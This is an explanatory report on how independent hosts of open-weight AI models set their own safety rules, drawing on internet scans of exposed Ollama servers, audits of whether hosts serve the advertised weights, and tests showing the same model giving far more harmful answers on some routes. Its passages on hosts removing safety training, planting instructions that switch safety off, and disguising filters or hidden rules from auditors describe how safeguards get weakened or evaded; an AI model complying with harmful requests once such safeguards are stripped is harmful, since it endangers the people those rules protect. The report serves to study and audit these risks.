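# Open AI models run by many independent hosts: what happens when each host sets its own safety rules

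## What is a host, and what can it change about an open model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text, and a copy works as well on someone else's hardware as on the developer's. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines openness only by the availability of the weights, so a model can count as open even if its training data and code are private and its licence forbids some uses. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are families of open-weight models. Whoever runs a copy of such a model decides what that copy will and won't do. A closed model, like most of those behind ChatGPT, runs only where its developer allows, so the developer makes that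 decision for every user.

An open model reaches its user through several parties. The developer trains the model and releases the weights. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the files, though it can refuse to list some. A host runs a copy of the model and handles requests, either its own or other people's. Sometimes a service called a router passes each request to one of several hosts offering the same model, often the cheapest or fastest. One party can have several roles. For example, Google both trains and serves Gemma, and someone running a model on a laptop is both host and user.

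The answers people tend to attribute to "Llama" come from a served system, meaning the weights together with everything the host put around them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same distinction between a model and a system. OpenAI normally publishes a "system card" with a new model, but chose "model card" here because other developers would build the systems. The card warns that some of those developers will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

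### The layers of local policy

A host's local policy is everything it decides about safety, starting with which version of a model to run. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and sometimes in both a raw form that only continues text and a form that follows instructions and declines some requests. Other people then publish fine-tunes, which are versions they have trained further, for example for legal work or for a language the developer neglected. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training.

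A host can also compress a model by rounding its parameters. A parameter commonly takes up 16 bits of memory. Rounding each one to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 4 gigabytes instead of 16 and fits on a home graphics card. Hosts do this to save money, and most of them probably don't think of it as a safety decision. But rounding loses detail, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists compression among the changes known to impair a model's safety.

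Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the host puts before every conversation and that users normally never see. The host might use them to tell the model that it works for a bank and should discuss nothing else, or that its users are adults who want no warnings. This layer is the easiest to change, because the host can rewrite the instructions in a minute and restore them the next day.

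A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks requests or answers and can block them. The host chooses which categories of content to block and how strict the threshold is. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Developers can release a filter alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can easily switch it off.

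The remaining layers concern people more than software. A usage policy is a written list of permitted and forbidden uses. The developer may attach one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss alongside a very permissive licence, and the host may write its own. For customer checks, a host may require nothing, an email address or payment card, or proof of identity and a stated purpose. Logging covers what the host records, how long it keeps the records and whether anyone reads them. The response to abuse may be a warning, a slower service, a closed account or a call to the police.

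These last layers depend heavily on each other. A host needs logs to notice abuse and accounts to ban abusers. If it has neither, it can't enforce its usage policy.

### One question at three hosts

Suppose a user types, "Which machines on this network could someone get into from outside, and how would I check?" Network administrators ask this as part of their job, and an intruder would ask it in the same words.

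Now imagine three hosts that all start from the same open-weight model.

A firm sells a homework assistant to schools. It runs the model as the developer released it, but adds instructions to keep to school subjects and a request filter that is strict about anything resembling hacking. The filter blocks such a question before it reaches the model, and the user sees a short apology. The firm logs the block and includes it in a weekly report to the school. If the user is the school's own technician, they have to look for the answer elsewhere.

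A security consultancy runs a model fine-tuned for security work. Its instructions tell the model that users are professional testers with the network owner's written permission. The consultancy doesn't filter requests, but it blocks ready-made attack code in answers. Staff sign in with work accounts, and the consultancy keeps each exchange with the client's file for a year. The user gets a long, specific answer.

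A hobbyist runs a compressed copy on a gaming PC and has left it open so that friends can use it. The hobbyist has added no instructions or filters, and keeps no accounts or logs, so nobody else will know that an exchange took place. The model's answer depends entirely on the developer's training, so it is probably general advice with a reminder to get permission. If the next message reveals that the network belongs to a neighbour, only that training can stop the model from helping, and compression may have weakened the training's effect.

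The consultancy is the only one of the three hosts that knows exactly who asked and why, and it can dismiss them. Judged by the answers alone, though, it looks the most dangerous, because its answer would help an intruder most. The hobbyist has made hardly any decisions. A permissive host is one that serves requests most others refuse. The term describes the served system's output and leaves open whether anyone considered what the system should refuse. If a router picks hosts by price, a user could be subject to one host's policy on Monday and another's on Tuesday without realising it.

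### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can intervene at any time after launch. On releasing weights, it gives up at least four ways of doing so:

- It no longer sees the requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers do not observe use by default, whether the copy runs on a private computer, on a rented cloud machine or at a company that specialises in serving models.
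- It can't limit how many requests one person sends. A spammer who would hit a cap on a closed service can run an open-weight model day and night, and pays only for hardware and electricity.
- It can't revoke access. A repository can take the files down, which makes the model harder to get, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on.
- It can't force an update. The developer can publish a safer version and hope that hosts switch to it.

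Two incidents show why the last two matter. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote and which nobody could have recalled in the same way. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The developer of an open-weight model could not do this, even if a government ordered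 it to.

Some indirect evidence suggests that hosts are often slow to update when nobody makes them. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for machines running Ollama, a popular free program for serving open-weight models. For five security flaws that a newer version of Ollama had fixed, between 0.43% and 2.9% of the machines on older versions had upgraded in place by the end, depending on the flaw. These figures cover the serving program, not the weights, and some operators may have moved to a new machine instead of upgrading the old one. Still, the same operators seem unlikely to replace a model quickly because its developer has found a safety problem.

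Developers can do little after releasing an open model, so a lot depends on what they learn beforehand. OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in the hands of malicious users. It concluded that the model would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology, because existing ones already came close on most tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release.

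Their paper is the fullest account of what developers might still do. It sets out 16 open problems in five groups: choosing training data so that a model never learns certain dangerous things, training it to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing what happens to it after release. It covers only technical safeguards that matter specifically for open weights and that a user can't trivially disable, so it leaves out filters, usage policies, customer checks and misuse monitoring. These are more or less the layers described above. Local policy consists of the protections that depend on a particular host's choice, while research on open-weight safety tries to build ones that hold wherever the model runs.

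In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall links the problem to the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control. Developers keep some influence because they can write licence terms and talk to hosts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with companies that specialise in serving models, since these companies at least know which models they are running. How well this works depends on who the hosts are.

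### Who the hosts are

Whether a cloud company is the host depends on which service the customer uses. Amazon's Bedrock service offers ready-to-use models, so Amazon is the host and sets the local policy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out bare machines. A customer who installs a model on one of these is the host, and the cloud company may not know what is running.

Specialist inference firms, such as Together, run open-weight models for paying customers, mainly software developers. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) These firms have terms of service and a reputation to lose.

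Many businesses run their own copy of a model for their staff. Hospitals and banks have reason to, because it keeps confidential data in-house. The users are employees, so ordinary workplace discipline largely replaces the checks that other hosts would run on customers.

Hobbyists, students and researchers also host models, on a machine at home or a cheap rented server. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched an index of internet-connected machines for 15 tools that people use to run or build on language models. They found 320,102 publicly reachable services, of which 88,257 were on Amazon's network. More than 100,000 were with operators too small to name individually. They take these to be minor cloud firms, universities, hobbyists and the like.

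### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

The best-known study of this long tail is *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, to find machines where Ollama accepts requests from anyone. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet without requiring a password.

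Over 293 days, the scan recorded 175,108 distinct machines in 130 countries. According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, about 30% were in China and just over 20% in the United States. Most appeared only intermittently, and about 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 machines, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. A group of about 5,000 machines within that core was reachable 87% of the time.

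At least 201 machines, about one in 870, ran standing instructions that explicitly switch safety off. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scan could only read instructions that a machine displays openly. The count doesn't cover hosts that had picked a fine-tune without safety training, since those need no such instructions. The other 174,907 machines were open to strangers too, and they lacked the central monitoring, usage limits and abuse teams that a commercial service has. Nearly half also advertised the ability to operate other software, so a request to one of them could do more than produce text.

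The scattered machines largely ran the same few model families. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third however the researchers weighted the data, and 72% of the model files they saw used 4-bit compression. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility is spread over thousands of homes and server rooms while everyone depends on a few developers. A mildly hopeful reading is that a host that never thinks about safety will mostly run what the developer shipped, so careful safety training by three or four developers reaches many careless hosts, though it doesn't stop a host that wants to remove it.

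Attribution was poor because up to 19% of the machines could not be classified by type of network, and many of the rest were on home connections, where no provider has an obvious way to intervene. Attribution improves when machines are weighted by days online. Xu and colleagues trace almost 47% of that weighted total to ten cloud and hosting companies, and they argue that warnings from those companies would achieve more than pursuing operators one by one.

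### Why a scan is not a census

The figure 175,108 counts machines that left one program open to outside connections at some point in 293 days. As an estimate of the number of hosts, it overcounts in some ways and undercounts in others.

A scan of this kind misses nearly every commercially important host. Cloud services, inference firms and most businesses put their models behind a login or a firewall, where the scan can't detect them. These hosts probably handle far more requests than the exposed machines do. Xu and colleagues list further gaps in their scan, including machines that use a non-standard port or the newer internet address format.

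It also counts things that are not hosts in any useful sense. Some owners never meant to serve strangers and don't know that they do. One machine whose address changes can look like several. Other machines are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 servers that the company Vectoral set up to look carelessly exposed. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of those addresses sent a request for a model to write anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as listing the available models.

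Later counts vary widely, mostly because they use different methods. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter post, repeats a search that Cisco's researchers had made seven months earlier. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a count by the company Mysterium VPN, which found a login on only 2% of the systems it examined. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports the newest figure, from the security company Rapid7.

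| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Index entries for 15 tools | 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, reported January 2026 | Distinct Ollama machines | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Addresses answering a daily scan for Ollama | 152,137 over the year, 16,059 on the last day |
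| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Search-engine results for Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| Paganini | Reported September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The first and third rows give very different counts. In April 2025 an index search found 155,423 Ollama services, and five days later a live scan found 16,821, the highest daily figure of that year. The most likely explanation is that the index still listed machines that had long since gone offline. In the year-long scan the median address stayed visible for five days, so a running total soon becomes much larger than the number online at any one moment. The number of exposed Ollama machines a user could reach today is on the order of ten thousand, or a few tens of thousands at most.

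The trend is harder to determine. Cisco's search in September 2025 had returned only 1,139 machines, and better indexing accounts for some of the jump to 25,000. Xu and colleagues, who kept their method constant, found that the number grew 53% over the year. Censys (2026) reports that exposed AI infrastructure, a broader category, grew 63% in nine months. Rapid7 and the year-long scan probably covered different populations, so Rapid7's low figure is weak evidence of a sharp fall since then. Rapid7 found more servers in Germany than in China, whereas China led by a wide margin in the year-long scan.

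Rapid7's scan complicates the definition of a host, because on an open Ollama server the person who chose a model and wrote its standing instructions may not be the person who pays to run the machine. Strangers can add, copy or create models on such a server as well as use them, and 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 55%, showed signs that a stranger had been there. A combined 1,190 servers listed GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, which are closed models that nobody can download. Cornelißen thinks these entries were small models under false names.

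## How differently does the same model behave from host to host?

Hosts of the same open-weight model differ widely in speed, reliability and maximum answer length. They also differ in the text they return, and at least one has served a different model from the one it advertised. Less is known about how much they differ in safety, meaning which harmful requests they help with, because most comparisons of hosts don't include harmful requests.

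### Differences in service

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts between October and December 2025, using request logs, price lists and speed tests from AI Ping, a Chinese router. They argue that a model's name tells customers too little about what they are buying. They define a service as a combination of eight things:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

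Here v is the model version, p the host, π the request format, W the amount of text the service can handle at once, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. A change in any of these makes a different service, so one host's DeepSeek-V3.2 might be a different service in December than it was in October.

Prices varied little, with most hosts charging about the same as the developer for popular models. Speed varied much more. When AI Ping chose the host for each request, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced text about 90% faster on average than through its developer's own service. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests, others on nearly 5%. Some hosts reduced the amount of text a model could handle, which rules them out for jobs such as searching long documents. Customers also kept using old versions after newer ones came out, probably because they had already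 built and tested products with the old ones.

The study didn't measure refusals or the quality of answers, so it can't show whether one host refuses more than another. Its authors don't claim that hosts offering the same model name run the same weights, and none of the eight terms in their definition covers a host's filters or standing instructions. The authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that choosing a host is complicated, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest.

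Still, differences in service can look like differences in safety. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the router OpenRouter listed two hosts for DeepSeek R1 on 27 May 2026. One capped answers at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other at about 16,000. R1 reasons at length before it answers, so it could hit the lower cap before writing anything harmful, and a careless tester would count that as safe behaviour. In Li and colleagues' data, some hosts reported a failed request as a success with an empty reply, which a tester could easily mistake for a filter blocking the request.

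### Do hosts run the weights they advertise?

A host can save money by compressing a model or swapping in a smaller one, and the customer sees only the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The tester chooses some prompts and collects answers from two places: a copy of the original weights, and the host's endpoint, which is the address where it offers the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies will give different answers. The test therefore asks whether each possible answer is equally likely from both. Its null hypothesis is that for every prompt x and answer y,

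P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the probability of that answer from the original weights and Q its probability from the host.

To check this, the test scores how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then computes

average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the host's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

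If the host runs the original weights, its answers resemble the reference answers about as much as the reference answers resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. Repeating the calculation on two batches of reference answers shows how much the result can vary by chance. The host fails if its result is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression.

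Gao and colleagues applied it in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints, where nine companies offered four Llama models. They didn't penalise hosts for using the common 16-bit format, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the full-precision weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model. Every endpoint at Azure and Together passed. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.)

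The hosts have changed their models and software since then, so the count is mainly of historical interest. It also didn't measure how safe the hosts were, because the prompts asked the models to continue Wikipedia paragraphs, write code and follow everyday instructions. A host that blocked every question about hacking could pass, because nothing in the test would trigger its filter. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on unofficial resellers, warns that passing doesn't guarantee that a reseller serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a newer method, which sends requests that would be harder for a host to recognise as an audit.

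In a more recent audit, *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asks a model for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound" and compares them with a record of how often each of 94 models gives each answer. Forty answers identify the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026 he tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, where prices for a single model differed by as much as thirtyfold. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not explain the remaining two.

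Outright substitution therefore seems rare, at least on OpenRouter, but smaller differences are common. Parikh found that 22 of the 96 endpoints, including the four mismatches, gave noticeably different answers from other hosts of the same model. Reasoning settings accounted for some of this. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never at three. These results don't show that hosts have improved since 2024, when 11 of 31 failed, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared each host with the developer's weights, while Parikh compared hosts with each other and would miss a change that every host of a model had made.

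Standing instructions also cause errors in both statistical tests. When a host runs exactly the right weights but adds its own instructions, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejects the model 67% of the time and the newer test 53%, according to earlier work that Parikh cites. That is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know whether the weights are genuine, but it may be a useful safety warning, since added instructions can change what the model refuses.

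### Do published safety tests apply to what a host serves?

Developers usually publish safety tests with a new model, and customers might assume that the results hold wherever they use it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts to see whether anyone could confirm this. None of the 13 met the paper's full standard, which required them to identify the version they tested, show users which version was answering them, and explain what changes would lead them to test again or limit their earlier claims.

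The paper also describes four small experiments on live systems. In one, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently from endpoint to endpoint. Others showed differences between languages on a single service and changes over 30 days. The paper presents these experiments as illustrations, so they don't establish how much DeepSeek's hosts differ in general. The researchers couldn't trace the variation to a cause, because no public record tied the endpoints to a tested version.

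In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar conclusion about nine developers and seven hosts. Only one host, Together, told customers how far it had compressed each model. Together and Groq both offered gpt-oss-120b, for example, but Groq didn't publish the precision it used. Replicate came closest to making its service checkable. It labels each deployment with a code computed from the files' contents, so an evaluator can test a version and return to it later.

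Filters also differ. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own service for software developers does not. Someone who tested GPT-5 through one company could misjudge what the other would block. Testers may also run into legal trouble, because six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader bans on competitive use, and Together's terms forbid it too.

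### Measured differences in safety

The clearest safety gap so far comes from a closed model. In June 2026, an independent researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through both OpenRouter and Google's own service. Each request went to both at the same time, with identical instructions and settings. Eleven AI models from different companies then graded the answers. According to the median grader, OpenRouter returned 57 harmful answers per 100 requests and Google's service returned 12.

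Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since sending the requests through OpenRouter twice produced no comparable difference. The version label didn't explain it either, because two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version still differed in a follow-up test. In the original test, both routes refused nearly all of the 14 most dangerous requests. Almost all of the difference came from the other 85 requests that the researcher could compare, on subjects such as fraud and hacking. The rates also changed over time, and by a simpler automatic count, harmful answers under one dated version fell from 57 to 19 per 100 in twelve days.

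This shows that one model name can come with two very different levels of safety, but not how often that happens, because the researcher tested one model through one router with 100 requests, using instructions that encouraged the model to comply. Gemini's weights are also private, so no independent host could have modified them. OpenRouter's labels suggest that Google ran the systems behind both routes in the follow-up, though outsiders can't confirm it. A host of an open-weight model can change more, including the weights, so gaps of this size are probably possible there too. The researcher cites a broader May 2026 study of 79 models and 24 providers on OpenRouter, which also found that safety under the same model name depended on the provider.

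Direct comparisons for open-weight models are weaker. *Safety as a Paid Feature* compares free and paid versions of seven models, several of them open. The biggest gap was for DeepSeek R1, whose free version complied 50 percentage points more often, but with 18 prompts, that is a difference of about nine answers. For two models, including gpt-oss-120b, the paid version complied more often. The comparison is too small to support a general rule about free services, and the paper does not identify the cause of the differences.

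There is better evidence that the layers around a model can matter as much as its training. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1 entirely because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A host that offered equally well-trained weights without a filter could not assume it would match the perfect scores.

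A model's behaviour can also depend on how people reach it. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared four models in consumer apps and through an API, the plain connection that software uses. One protective behaviour, which the study calls safety confirmation, appeared with every model in at least one version of the apps, but in none of the thirty API responses collected per model. Many hosts of open-weight models sell only API access, so their customers would have to add such protections themselves.

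An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between topics. In one series of experiments, five open models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. One of them, Mistral Nemo, complied with every surveillance request and 26.7% of trafficking requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that they often refused even harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups but were much worse at resisting attacks on disabled people.

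Two hosts could therefore have the same average and fail on different subjects. A higher average also isn't always better. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology, calls the refusal rate a misleading measure of safety because it doesn't show whether a model separates dangerous requests from legitimate research. Half of the 18 models it tested also gave partial help with requests that could serve either purpose, which a count of refusals doesn't show. A useful comparison of hosts would need both harmful and harmless requests, with separate results for each subject.

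### How a host can weaken safety by accident

A host may make a model less safe without intending to, for example by fine-tuning it on legal documents. This training adjusts the same parameters that the developer's safety training adjusted, and the documents may contain no examples of when to refuse. Side effects can also appear in text unlike the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, and after a single pass, their test could detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

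That experiment measured changes in ordinary text, so it doesn't show how many refusals a model loses. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee that the model will stay safe after a later update. A host that fine-tunes a well-tested model would therefore have to test the result again, even if the new training data look harmless.

In recent tests, compression affected safety differently from model to model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. After compression, Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often in a test that applied stronger pressure, and the third model showed no significant change. Kaya graded a sample of the answers by hand, without knowing which version had produced them,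 and estimated the rise for Qwen at 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The automatic grader's estimate was 6 points.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that two medical or general-purpose models refused fewer harmful medical requests when compressed to 4 bits. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives almost identical refusal rates for Beam before and after compression.

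| Source | Model | What it measured | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Compliance with harmful requests | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful content under pressure, automatic grading | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal of harmful medical requests | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* | Meditron-7B | Refusal of harmful medical requests | 10.2% | 7.3% |
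| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | Refusal or redirection of harmful requests | 88.9% | 88.5% |

Kaya's experiments help to explain the disagreement. The effect of compression on refusals depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which varies with the model and the compression method. When Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in random patterns, individual patterns moved the results by several points, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the change. Another common 4-bit format affected neither Llama nor Qwen.

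So a host can't predict the effect of compression from the "4-bit" label and has to compare each compressed copy with the original. Few small hosts are likely to do that. Kaya notes that people usually check only whether a compressed model is still capable, and most of the model files that SentinelLABS saw on exposed machines were 4-bit copies. The compressed Llama model also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so its result wasn't purely a gain for safety. A host's choice of model probably matters more than whether it compresses the model. In the medical tests, the uncompressed models refused from 10.2% to 74.9% of harmful requests, a far wider range than any change that compression caused.

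Outdated software can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay the same. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an August 2025 test in which the company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam at different hosts. Scores ran from 36.7% to 93.3%, and the lowest came from a company that sells heavily compressed models. The model scored 80% on Azure because Azure's old serving software ignored the setting for how hard the model should think. After an update, Azure matched the best hosts at 93.3%.

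The exam measured ability, so it's unclear whether the fault also affected refusals. It could have, if the model needs to think about a request to recognize that it is harmful. Formatting mistakes are another possible cause. Each model has a particular template for its instructions and the user's message, and an earlier audit that Parikh cites found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official template. Some had added instructions, while others may have been set up wrongly. OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test that hosts of gpt-oss can run to catch some of these errors.

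### What an outside tester can tell apart

Someone with access only to a host's answers and bills can identify some causes fairly well:

- A completely different model is usually easy to spot. The endpoint that claimed to be Llama 4 Maverick gave Gemma's typical answers, called itself Gemma 4 and charged for the number of tokens that Gemma would count.
- Added instructions can show up on the bill. Parikh found 19 endpoints that charged for more input than their competitors did for the same message. At one of them the extra 19 tokens almost disappeared when he supplied his own instructions, which suggests that his text had replaced the host's default.
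- A filter often leaves a trace. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates requests that the surrounding system blocks, with an error or no output, from those that the model declines in its own words.

All of these signs can mislead. Some GPT-5 models knew the date even though Parikh's bill showed no charge for telling them, so a provider can pass information to a model without listing it. A host could also write its filter's message to sound like the model. An empty reply may just be a fault, as AI Ping's data show.

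Compression, light fine-tuning and changed settings are much harder to tell apart, because each slightly alters the probability of many answers. A failed equality test shows that something differs from the reference, but not which of these the host changed. The researcher who compared two routes could not determine whether the gap came from different weights, hidden instructions or some other part of the configuration. Small samples of refusals are also noisy. When Kaya compressed the models only to 8 bits, the overall rate of harmful answers barely moved, but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts.

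A model's own explanation doesn't reliably show what rules it was given. On one route in the Gemini follow-up, the model cited a strict rule in about one in ten refusals, but that rule was not in the researcher's instructions. The model may have invented it, or a hidden layer may have supplied it. Version labels are not much more reliable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 readings of a label that OpenAI provides to identify the configuration behind an answer. Over two months, none of the six model names tracked, including those with a fixed date, pointed to a stable enough configuration. The paper attributes this kind of instability largely to ordinary maintenance.

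A tester also can't tell from answers alone whether a host changed the model's behavior on purpose. A host that deliberately loosened its rules may give the same kinds of answers as one that downloaded a badly compressed file. The tester would need the host's own records to find out which happened, and would need attestation, which is evidence that others can verify, to prove which weights and settings produced an answer.

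## What is gained when hosts set their own rules?

The case for local policy is about differences that a host chooses, since nobody gains when a host weakens a model by accident. Supporters argue that a host can fit its rules to its users, that many hosts trying different rules will learn more than one developer could, and that hosts with different rules won't all make the same mistakes. Each claim has some merit but depends on conditions that model hosts often don't meet.

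### Fitting rules to users

A host often knows who is using its model, while the developer doesn't, so the host can set rules that suit its users. A hospital pharmacist needs to know how much of a drug is dangerous, and a useful assistant would give a number. If a 13-year-old asks a school's assistant the same question, the school may reasonably want it to send them to an adult. A security firm wants detailed answers about breaking into networks, which the hospital and the school don't need. A developer who writes one rule for all three will get it wrong for at least one of them.

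Customs and laws also differ by country, though more on some subjects than others. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mapped the topics that several models refuse to discuss. The models behaved similarly on illegal activities but very differently on politics. Local rules therefore seem most useful for political questions and least useful for fraud or weapons, where people in most places want roughly the same refusals.

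Hosts can also adapt their rules to local languages and risks. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a filter on prompts in ten African languages and their English translations, together with English data about several African regions. One training example, which a team in California might not have thought to include, teaches a model to refuse to write a speech alleging, without evidence, that foreigners are backing a coup.

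A host that installs another organisation's filter also gets that organisation's priorities. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three open filters on English sentences from the web. Among sentences that older, simpler filters had let through, 69% of the flags from Meta's Llama Guard were for intellectual property or privacy, and 23% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were for politically sensitive topics. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, and a hospital hosting a model probably has more important concerns than copyright.

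### How Perplexity changed DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity wanted to use R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered with the government's line. Perplexity said it couldn't use the model without first dealing with "its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. According to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model using 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity did not disclose where the replacement answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

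Perplexity also evaluated the result. Its model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and AI models looked for evasive or sanitised answers. The company reported that the new model passed and was still as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

Rager and colleagues then independently tested a smaller version. At full precision, it answered questions on all the politically restricted topics they tried, but a compressed copy still refused ten groups of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been serving the compressed copy. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Until then, customers who chose the model because it lacked DeepSeek's political rules were still getting many of those rules.

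This is a good example of fit, because the refusals suited a company working under Chinese law but were useless to Perplexity's customers. It is weaker evidence that the new answers are unbiased. Perplexity's test measured whether the model dodged questions, and Perplexity chose the topics, supplied the answers and arranged the judging. Hosts are also free to retrain a model in any direction, so a host in another country could train one to refuse questions about that country's government and call that local fit too.

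### Whose values does a local model represent?

Research on adapting models to different communities is called pluralistic alignment. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of what a model should do when people disagree from that of who judges whether it has succeeded.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes an earlier system for handling disagreement, in which a main model draws on several "community" models, each meant to represent a different group. The main model can summarise all their answers, use the one that best suits the case, or combine their word probabilities so that its answers vary roughly as the population's would. A hospital with patients of many faiths might prefer the summary for questions about end-of-life care, while a religious school might want its assistant to follow one tradition.

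It is harder to settle whose judgement counts. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns that the earlier system relies on a strong assumption that is difficult to test, namely that each community model represents its community. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used ratings from real people, but the resulting model still depended on who rated the answers, what scale they used and how the researchers combined conflicting ratings.

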